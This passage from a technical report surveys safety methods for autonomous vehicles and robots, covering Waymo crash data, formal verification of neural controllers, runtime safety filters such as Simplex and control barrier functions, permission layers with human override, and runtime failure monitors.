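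The figures have other limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that the data still include few severe crashes. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's participation, partly answers the point about old cars. It found that Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles. No comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers. The results also do not cover Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out.

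There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers there. The evidence comes from several kinds of data with different weaknesses, and no plausible correction would reverse the finding.

### Few crashes and one broken rule

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken particular rules. The Austin school district documented 23 illegal passes of stopped school buses, according to Blad. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo said there had been no collisions in the Austin incidents.

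Such a fault barely changes the crash rate averaged over all miles. The fleet in the safety case meets 1,000 stopped buses a day and illegally passes ten. If one illegal pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child, that is one child every 1,000 days. In that time, Waymo's fleet would drive about 550 million miles at its recent pace, so the fault would add less than 0.002 serious crashes per million miles, under 1 per cent of the human benchmark. The company could truthfully report a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes even with a fault that an engineer could fix.

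Every car running the same software release is also likely to make the same error in the same circumstances, whereas one motorist who ignores a school bus's stop arm reveals little about the next. Testers therefore need a rate per encounter as well as a rate per mile. Calculating the rate per encounter for Austin would require the number of stopped school buses the cars met there, but Waymo's public figure is "thousands" of encounters a week across the country.

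The average does not count some violations. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 over what the state called "recurrent incursions" into construction zones. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and the incident that prompted the order involved no collision. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the company's crash rate per mile was falling in the same period.

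### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds in every case within a stated set, whereas testing examines one case at a time. For a neural-network controller, the engineer has to specify the set of inputs the network may receive and the property its output must satisfy. A program then calculates bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs.

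A toy example shows the calculation. A robot's network receives the distance d to an obstacle, between 1 and 2 metres, and the robot's speed v, between 1 and 1.5 metres per second. It has two internal units and outputs a braking force b, in metres per second squared:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − d), h₂ = max(0, d − v), b = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that the robot's braking, b, is always at least 0.8. Over the allowed inputs, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so b must lie between 0 and 3. That doesn't prove the property, because 0 is less than 0.8. The bounds are too loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both be at their lowest for the same d and v. If the program divides the inputs into 50 small boxes, each 0.1 wide in both directions, and repeats the calculation for each, the lowest bound it finds is 0.8, which is below the true minimum of 1 but high enough to prove the property. A failed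 proof may therefore mean only that the program needs to divide the inputs more finely.

Real networks have far more units, and the number of divisions can grow very quickly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. One property they checked was that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is ahead and approaching. They also proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which no known method stays fast as networks grow.

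Braking correctly once does not guarantee that the robot avoids the obstacle. *Reachability analysis* follows the whole set of possible states through repeated steps. If the robot starts 1.9 to 2.0 metres away at 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second, the network's output lies between 1.2 and 1.7. After a tenth of a second, the equations of motion place the robot 1.75 to 1.88 metres away at 1.23 to 1.38 metres per second. The program feeds that set back into the network and repeats the calculation. If no set includes a distance of zero, the robot can't hit the obstacle from any of the starting states, provided the distance sensor, the brakes and the equations are as accurate as the analysis assumes. Because each step's bounds are slightly too wide, the sets tend to grow, and after many steps they may include collisions that could never happen.

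### TaxiNet and the trouble with pictures

The toy controller receives two numbers with known limits, whereas a camera supplies thousands of numbers. No formula can tell which combinations of those numbers are pictures of a runway or a pedestrian.

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple rule then steers the aircraft back to the middle. Engineers can easily describe the aircraft's motion and the property they want to verify, that the aircraft stays on the runway, but it is hard to define the set of images the proof should cover. A set of all possible pixel values would include random noise, for which no network can give a right answer. Engineers can instead take one photograph and let every pixel vary slightly, but that leaves out images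 with a shadow across the runway, which changes many pixels a great deal.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) searched for failures rather than attempting a proof. They varied conditions such as the time of day and the clouds in a flight simulator, and found cases in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They used these findings to retrain the network, which removed several kinds of failure.

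Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the missing formula with a second network in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained an image generator to turn the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for other variation, into a plausible runway picture of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator and controller together form one network with few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. The researchers proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre for every picture the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a wet runway, the proof does not cover one. They therefore also measured how many real images closely match a generated one, but they could test only a sample, so the evidence that the proof applies to real images is statistical.

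Another substitute models the network's mistakes instead of the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They counted how often TaxiNet confused one position with another on a set of test images, then used those frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. The method works with a network of any size. It assumes that the test images represent those the aircraft will encounter and, in its simple form, that each error depends only on the aircraft's position. But a tyre mark that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next.

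### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Developers of high-stakes systems would supply three things: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the TaxiNet proof, the image generator and the equations of motion are the world model, staying on the runway is the specification, and reachability analysis is the verifier. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm per year.

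Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a symbolic model rather than the world itself, and is only as good as that model. He thinks nobody can model people, bodies or cities accurately enough, or measure their starting state accurately enough, for the results to count as guarantees. The specification can also be incomplete. "The aircraft stays on the runway" covers almost everything needed for taxiing, but nobody has written down everything that a household robot must not do.

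Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model that cannot accurately predict what a pedestrian will do can instead allow for everything she could do. On a street, this would force cars to drive very slowly. Suppose she stands one metre from the car's path and could step out at 2 metres per second. A car about to pass her would have half a second to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could be going no faster than about 5 km/h. For the car to pass her at 40 km/h, the model has to include the assumption that people on pavements rarely step out. The evidence for that assumption comes from counting how often they do, which has the same limits as any other count.

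Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be uncertain. They suggest keeping several candidate models and bounding the risk across them. They also suggest monitoring the running system for observations that the models did not allow for, so that it can switch to a safe fallback. This approach is reasonable for a warehouse or a runway, where the fallback is to stop and the owner controls who enters. It is much weaker for a city street, where harm may follow an unexpected observation in less than a second.

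Since 2024, the clearest progress has been in verification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), including Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the proof language where they did best and 27 per cent in the one where they did worst. But people had supplied every specification, and ordinary programs don't have to account for things like pedestrians, which are hard to specify. Making proofs easier to produce will help engineers most with the parts of a robot that they can describe exactly, such as the code that checks whether a proposed speed is low enough to stop in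 time.

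## Limiting actions while the system runs

A short program that checks whether a robot could stop in time is much easier to prove correct than the network that drives the robot. Engineers can therefore place such a program between the network and the motors as a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that could lead to harm. The proof needs to cover only the filter and the equipment it relies on, not the network.

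### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts. An unverified, high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller, verified in advance, stands by to keep the machine safe. A decision module, also verified, switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

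*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the machine's job. For the delivery robot, it might only brake in a straight line. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The unverified controller in such a design can be a human pilot.

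The difficult part is deciding when to switch. One method is to run a fast version of reachability analysis during the drive and switch if the positions the car could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the positions another car could reach.

Simplex guarantees that the machine stays in states from which the backup can keep it safe, provided the measurements and the model of its motion are right. The machine performs worse whenever the backup is in control. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design never gives control back. A delivery robot that braked for a pigeon would therefore stay stopped. The paper's version returns control once it is safe and retrains the network on what went wrong.

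*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. Before each step, the backup must supply a complete plan for reaching safety after that step, and the decision module checks the plan. If the plan fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In a case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

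### The smallest sufficient correction

Simplex replaces the network's action completely, while a *control barrier function* allows a filter to change only as much of it as necessary. Engineers define the safe set with a function h of the machine's state x. The function is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then requires that

ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and may shrink quickly. At the boundary, h is zero, so it may not shrink at all, and the machine can't cross. Among the actions u that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the network proposed:

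u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x)

Suppose the delivery robot is heading straight for a person standing still, and h is its distance from her minus a margin of half a metre. If α is 1 per second, its speed may not exceed the value of h. At 2.5 metres from her the limit is 2 metres per second, so a proposed speed of 1.5 passes unchanged. At 1.5 metres the filter cuts the speed to 1, and at 0.7 metres to 0.2. If the robot approaches diagonally, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity that points towards her.

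This robot starts to slow down 2 metres from the person, well before it has to. Raising α to 3 would let it keep full speed until 1 metre, but it would then have to slow at 4.5 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it will need 0.75 metres to stop and will go 0.25 metres into the margin. The guarantee therefore holds only if the machine can carry out the correction, so engineers have to build its braking limits into h. The filter also checks only one step ahead, so a robot that should go around an obstacle may stop in front of it instead.

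### Rules about the order of events

Some rules can't be expressed as a distance. The car at the school bus, for example, must stay stopped until the lights have been off for 2 seconds. Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, describes how to turn such a rule into a *shield*, a filter that blocks any action that could leave the machine unable to keep the rule.

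A program builds the shield by treating the situation as a game in which the surroundings always respond in the worst possible way. It works backwards from the states that break the rule to find every state from which the machine can always avoid breaking it. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per move and must never lose power away from its charger. It is four moves from the charger and has five units left. Moving one step farther away breaks no rule yet, but leaves four units for a five-move trip, so the shield blocks the move.

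The shield guarantees that the machine will follow the rule indefinitely, if the simplified model of the surroundings includes everything that can happen and the software reads the relevant facts correctly. But the number of states grows very quickly with the number of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Shields also have the same problem as guaranteed safe AI on city streets, where cars can barely move if the model allows for everything pedestrians could do.

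### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with that problem by stating how badly other road users may behave. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their best-known formula gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b_r − v_f² ÷ 2b_f

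Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes hard, at b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For example, one car is following another, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car must respond by braking at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

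RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash as long as everyone stays within the assumed limits, so somebody else can still run into it. How much performance the car loses depends on the assumptions. If the rear car can count on braking at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the gap it must keep grows to about 40 metres. A human driver who follows one second behind leaves 20 metres. Other drivers may move into the longer gap, and the car then has to drop back. Milder assumptions let the car keep up with traffic but leave more situations outside the guarantee. An auditor can at least see which assumptions the company chose, because it has to write them down as a few numbers.

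### When the measured distance is wrong

All these methods rely on measurements. Suppose the delivery robot has a simple filter that lets it continue until the last moment it can still stop in time. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.3 metres before the brakes engage and 0.75 metres while braking, so the filter acts when a person is 1.05 metres away.

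If the perception software overstates the distance by 0.4 metres, she is really only 0.65 metres away when the filter acts. After the reaction time, 0.35 metres remain, and the robot hits her at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.35) = √1.2 ≈ 1.1 metres per second

The proof that the filter stops the robot in time is valid, but it assumes the robot has the correct distance to the person. If the robot doesn't detect the person at all, the filter never acts and the robot hits her at full speed.

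Engineers can add a margin of 0.4 metres to cover measurement errors of that size. When the measurement is accurate, the robot then stops 0.4 metres farther from people than it needs to, and on a crowded pavement it may hardly move. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, they cover 1.7 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the filter has to act when the person is about 2.7 metres away.

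A safety filter can close a use gap but not a detection gap. Once the software has detected a person, the filter can stop the robot even if the network does not act on the detection. But a filter that relies on the network's perception shares its errors. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so a filter using the same prediction would have let the car continue. Volvo's braking system had its own radar, so switching that system off removed an independent protection.

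### Adding a filter to a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model usually outputs movements without a list of obstacles, so a filter on those movements has to detect obstacles itself. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter for robot arms, called AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a milk carton. A second program locates that object in the image, and depth cameras map it as a cloud of points. AEGIS encloses the points in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, then uses a control barrier function to correct the robot's movements so that the two stay apart. The correction alone takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2 per cent of each control cycle.

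To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 of the simulated LIBERO tasks, with 1,600 attempts in all. They compared the π0.5 policy with and without the filter. Tasks in the "Long" group have more steps.

| Tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
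| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter raised success in three of the four groups, partly because an arm that knocks over an obstacle may then be unable to see its target. Success fell in the longer tasks. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as higher above the table, where the arm may behave erratically. An attempt counts as completed even if the arm hit something on the way. Based on the averages, the robot could have finished without a collision in anywhere from 36 to 67.5 per cent of attempts.

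Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the ellipsoid completely encloses the right object, but the arm still hit something in 31 per cent of attempts. They attribute most of these collisions to perception, because AEGIS sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. To remove noise, the program discards the fifth of the points that lie farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can also cut off a real corner. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

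Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight arrangements from the Object group. AEGIS avoided collisions in every attempt at two of them but in only 32 per cent of attempts at another. The paper's own method, which applies the constraints while the model is generating its movements, avoided collisions in 84 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 75 per cent for AEGIS. It was slower, taking about 306 steps per attempt to AEGIS's 201. Some of its average step counts exceed the 300-step limit that Hu and colleagues used, so it probably had more time to succeed.

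### Hazards that geometry cannot express

A barrier around a child can keep a robot from touching her, but it will not stop the robot from putting a hot pan within her reach. That hazard depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4o to identify unsafe positions for an object the robot is holding, relative to each other object in the scene. For example, a cup of water must not go above a laptop, so the robot's safety filter treats the space over the laptop as an obstacle. The same method can make the robot approach some boundaries at a quarter of its usual speed. A rule to keep the cup upright is weaker, because the filter penalizes tilting but can still allow some.

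When the researchers asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99 per cent of the more than 50 correct limits in a test set. But only 60 per cent of the limits it proposed were correct, and the many unnecessary ones would slow the robot and leave it less room to move. The researchers had adjusted their questions until the model did well on that test set, so accuracy on new objects may be lower.

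The researchers then had people steer a real robot arm by remote control. When the arm carried a cup near a laptop and some books, it spent 42 per cent of the time violating at least one limit with an ordinary collision filter, and none with the new filter. The new filter allowed no violations in 40 runs. This shows that the filter enforces the limits it receives, but not that those limits were complete, because the researchers counted violations only against the limits in force, including those the model had written.

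The people around a robot can also set limits. The system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) fits a spoken-style instruction to one of several templates, locates the objects it mentions, and passes the result to a filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests commands of the form "avoid the [obstacle]". A command like this can tell the robot to avoid a vase, but it can't express the rule about hot pans and children.

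Engineers can instead leave the rule in words and have a model judge whether an action breaks it. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a robot constitution. They had AI models draft rules from hospital injury reports and edited images of homes and offices, then amend the rules automatically. Amending one constitution raised agreement with human judgments of which instructions were undesirable from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Their best result was 84.3 per cent, which leaves errors in nearly one case in six. Some of those errors allow harmful actions and others block harmless ones. But anyone can read the rules and propose changes to them, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

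*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise physical danger. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenes 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best score for predicting whether an action would make an injury more or less likely was 74 per cent. With video instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks dropped by 40 percentage points and Claude's by 27.

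The models did even worse when they had to apply a particular robot's limits. In one kind of question, the instructions gave the most the robot could lift, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that it could pick up. Across 164 such tests of physical limits, models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning time and special training both helped. All of these models are about a year old.

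A moving robot has little time to reason, however. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that a model can make about one check per second. In that time the delivery robot travels 1.5 metres, which is more than its stopping distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could prevent an injury were also off by 0.75 seconds on average. Models are therefore better suited to approving a task or setting limits before the robot moves, and a fast geometric filter can then enforce those limits during the movement.

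Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that Google's new reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop if somebody comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid robot and resumed work only when the area was clear. But the model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including any use where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Using it as the only protection for people near a robot would go against that instruction.

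### Permissions, rollback and human override

A model that recognises hazards well may still lack information about the rules of the place where it works. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, notes that testing a model does not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling authorisation in a separate *runtime governance layer*.

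In this design, the AI agent plans the task but cannot move the robot directly. It requests named skills, such as "grasp object", and each skill has a file that lists the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. The layer first checks whether the robot may use that skill at that site. A policy check then allows the request, changes it, refuses it or sends it to a person. For instance, it might allow a grasp near people only with less force and speed.

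Once the robot is moving, a runtime monitor checks for rule violations and can pause it. A recovery program may then retry the skill, return the robot to an earlier safe position or hand control to a person. People can also approve risky actions beforehand or interrupt them at any time, and every decision is logged. The rules are stored outside the agent, so a site manager can change them without retraining it.

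Qin and colleagues tested the layer in simulation with six skills and four types of site, and inserted violations at random. It blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised requests, compared with 59.5 per cent for a fixed set of rules. Two simpler designs that check requests only before the robot moves did equally well. Once the robot was moving, those two detected no violations, while the full layer detected 61.3 per cent. The full layer also recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures, compared with 38.3 per cent for the better of the two. Returning the robot to an earlier state worked only 53.3 per cent of the time, in part because some skills can't be undone.

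The detection figure is weak evidence about real robots because the researchers chose it in advance. They set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation at 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on the type of site, for an average of 60 per cent. The monitor was worst at detecting people who came too close, noticing them only 24.8 per cent of the time. It looked for people only at sites that the rules described as shared with humans. On a real site, a person who wanders into an area reserved for robots may need that protection most.

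The test of human override had a similar limit. The layer held back every risky request that lacked approval, and without the override all of them went ahead. But the simulation generated the approvals at random, so the result shows that the layer enforces approval decisions and leaves open whether a person would make good ones.

Qin and colleagues accept that the design fits end-to-end policies poorly, because these produce a continuous stream of movements instead of requests for named skills. For such policies, the limits would have to apply to speeds and positions, as in a control barrier function. If the layer crashes, the robot halts by default, which the researchers concede may itself cause failures when time is critical.

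## Detecting failures and asking a person for help

Safety filters and permission checks enforce written rules. A robot arm can fail without breaking any of them, for example by gripping a cup badly or circling a drawer handle without opening the drawer. A *runtime monitor* checks the system as it runs and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing, so that the robot can stop, try again or ask a person for help.

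### Scores and alarms

Most monitors reduce everything that has happened so far to a single number, which is higher when the run looks more suspicious:

alarm = the first moment t at which score(observations and actions up to t) > threshold

The score has to separate failing runs from successful ones, and it has to rise early enough for someone to act. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, combine the two aims into one quantity for engineers to minimise:

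false-alarm rate + λ × average time of the first alarm in failed runs

The number λ sets how much weight the formula gives to an earlier alarm. As written, the formula leaves out failures that never trigger an alarm, because it averages only over those that do. Researchers therefore also report the share of failures caught.

### Five signals

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on 600 simulated runs of the π0.5 policy, half of them failures. They measured the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

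Some monitors look for *unfamiliar input*, meaning camera images unlike those from successful runs. Two of these monitors scored 0.87 and 0.88 on tasks from their training but only 0.66 and 0.67 on new tasks. A new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is failing.

Disagreement between successive plans is a sign that the policy is uncertain. Lack of progress is a sign that it is stuck, which a vision-language model can detect from video. Robometer, one such model trained on robot recordings, scored 0.78, or 0.92 after further training on successes and failures from the same tasks. It takes about half a second per assessment.

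The policy's *internal activations* are much cheaper to use because the policy computes them anyway. SAFE, a classifier that learns from the activations in successful and failed runs, scored 0.93. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor, a linear probe, scored 0.91 and takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. It estimates how much of the task remains and compares this with the usual schedule:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed ÷ average length of a successful run)

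If successful runs average 20 seconds and the probe estimates after 10 seconds that 80 per cent of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The formula also penalises a robot that is working slowly but well.

These signals all describe what has already happened, and an arm about to knock over a glass may look normal in every image so far. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add the *predicted consequences of the next action*. Their monitor has a detector, which scores the current image, and a predictor, which estimates what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after the next few movements and scores that estimate. To check that the predictor used the planned movements, they replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, fell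 from 76 to 67 per cent; guessing would score 50.

### How Sentinel works

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes in full Sentinel, which combines two of these signals because policies fail in two ways. Some become erratic and may hit things within moments. Others behave smoothly but make no progress, which is less urgent.

Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing the overlapping parts of a policy's successive plans. Many policies plan several movements ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. If an arm plans 16 movements, makes 8 and then plans another 16, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one.

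A single pair of plans is not enough, because these policies choose partly at random. An arm might sensibly pass a cup on either side. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures how far the whole set has shifted, then adds up the shifts over the run:

score = Σ distance(old plans for the shared moments, new plans for the same moments)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 90 of 100 sampled plans pass the cup on the left, and 85 do at the next planning step, a shift of 0.05. If the number instead drops from 90 to 20 and then rises to 70, the shifts are 0.7 and 0.5, and the arm may be heading for the cup itself. Engineers set the threshold for these shifts using a small set of successful runs, so they need no examples of failure.

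A robot that stands still passes this test, because each plan agrees with the last. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess, from the task description and the video so far, whether the robot is making progress. The two checks run in parallel, and either can raise the alarm. Agia reports that, in simulation and on real mobile robots, the two checks together caught over 97 per cent of failures by diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random noise.

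The consistency check has done much worse on other policies. In Liu and colleagues' tests on π0, the predecessor of π0.5, it caught 94 per cent of failures, but its balanced accuracy of 58 per cent implies it also raised an alarm in about 78 per cent of successful runs. They tested it without the vision-language model, but including that model could only have added alarms. The check was also slow because it sampled 32 plans at every step, which took 224 milliseconds compared with 67 for the policy alone. It can't be used in its original form on OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time.

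The progress check takes time. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a general vision-language model as a monitor and found that it needed 2.3 seconds per judgment. That delay is tolerable when an arm has stalled but not when it is about to drop something.

### Four monitors from 2026

The newer monitors are designed to be faster than Sentinel, and they differ most in the training data they need. Progress Probes, the linear probe described above, needs only successful runs. Hide-and-Seek and ReAP also need failed runs, but these need only a label for the final outcome.

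Such a label does not show when the failure began, and an arm that drops a plate at the end may have done everything right until then. Park and colleagues handle this by comparing a failed run with a successful one:

penalty = max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

The penalty disappears once the failed run's highest score is well above the successful run's highest score. A second penalty pushes the failed run's scores after their sharpest rise above those before it. Labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure gave a balanced accuracy about 19 percentage points lower.

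*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Siemens, describes a system for monitoring robots. The system first learns from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then trains on 52 or 100 runs in which people have marked the phases and failures. Once deployed, it needs only the instruction and the camera images, so it can monitor a robot whose software it can't access.

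| Monitor | Learns from | Tested on | Failures caught | False alarms | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | Successes and failures, labelled by outcome | Three policies in simulation; a real arm | Balanced accuracy 71–89% in simulation, 91–97% on the real arm | Counted in balanced accuracy | On average 2–8% of the run before the failure began |
| ReAP | Successes and failures, labelled by outcome | Four policies in simulation; three real two-arm tasks | 62 of 75 with OpenVLA; 51 of 60 with π0 | 21 of 75 successes; 3 of 90 | On average 8% and 5% of the run before the failure began |
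| Progress Probes | Successes only | 600 simulated and 120 real runs of π0.5 | In simulation, 19% by mid-run and 64% by the end | 5%, set by the threshold | Average alarm 60% of the way through the run |
| RoboMonitor | Unlabelled recordings, then 52 or 100 labelled runs | 40 simulated and 40 real runs, with recovery | 11 of 12 simulated; 15 of 18 real | None | Not reported |

Readers can't use the table to rank the monitors. Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested a version of SAFE on OpenVLA and the same ten simulated tasks, but its balanced accuracy was 82 per cent in the first study and 69 per cent in the second. The two teams calibrated and trained it somewhat differently, but the gap is larger than most of the improvements reported in the papers.

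The warning times are also less reliable than they look, because they cover only the failures that the monitors caught, and AI models, not people, marked when each failure began. In ReAP's OpenVLA test, 8 per cent of a failed run is about 43 time steps, or roughly two seconds at the simulator's usual 20 steps per second. Software can halt an arm in that time, but a remote person would need longer to assess the scene.

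Results on real robots come from small samples. When an arm poured coffee beans, Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe did worse than guessing at telling failed moments from successful ones, with a score of 0.26. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to affect the policy's activations. But a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same task, so 20 runs per task may be too few to trust either figure. RoboMonitor raised no false alarms in 40 real runs, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be about 7 per cent of runs. Its test is still the most practical of the four because the alarms triggered recovery attempts, 13 of 15 of which succeeded on the real robot, whereas Liu and colleagues recorded their alarms and let the robot continue.

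### Setting the threshold

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold with a stated false-alarm rate. Engineers collect n successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and a rate of 5 per cent, k is 95. A hundredth successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five. Its chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of scores. A 5 per cent rate requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 1 per cent rate requires at least 99. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches, so even a monitor that produced random scores could meet it.

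A single threshold is crude because scores rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the gripper touches something. Park and colleagues use one that changes with time:

threshold at t = average score at t + h × usual spread at t

They estimate the score's average and spread from some of the successful runs. For each remaining successful run, they find the furthest its score ever rose above the average, measured in multiples of the spread. They then choose h so that only a share α of these runs exceeds it.

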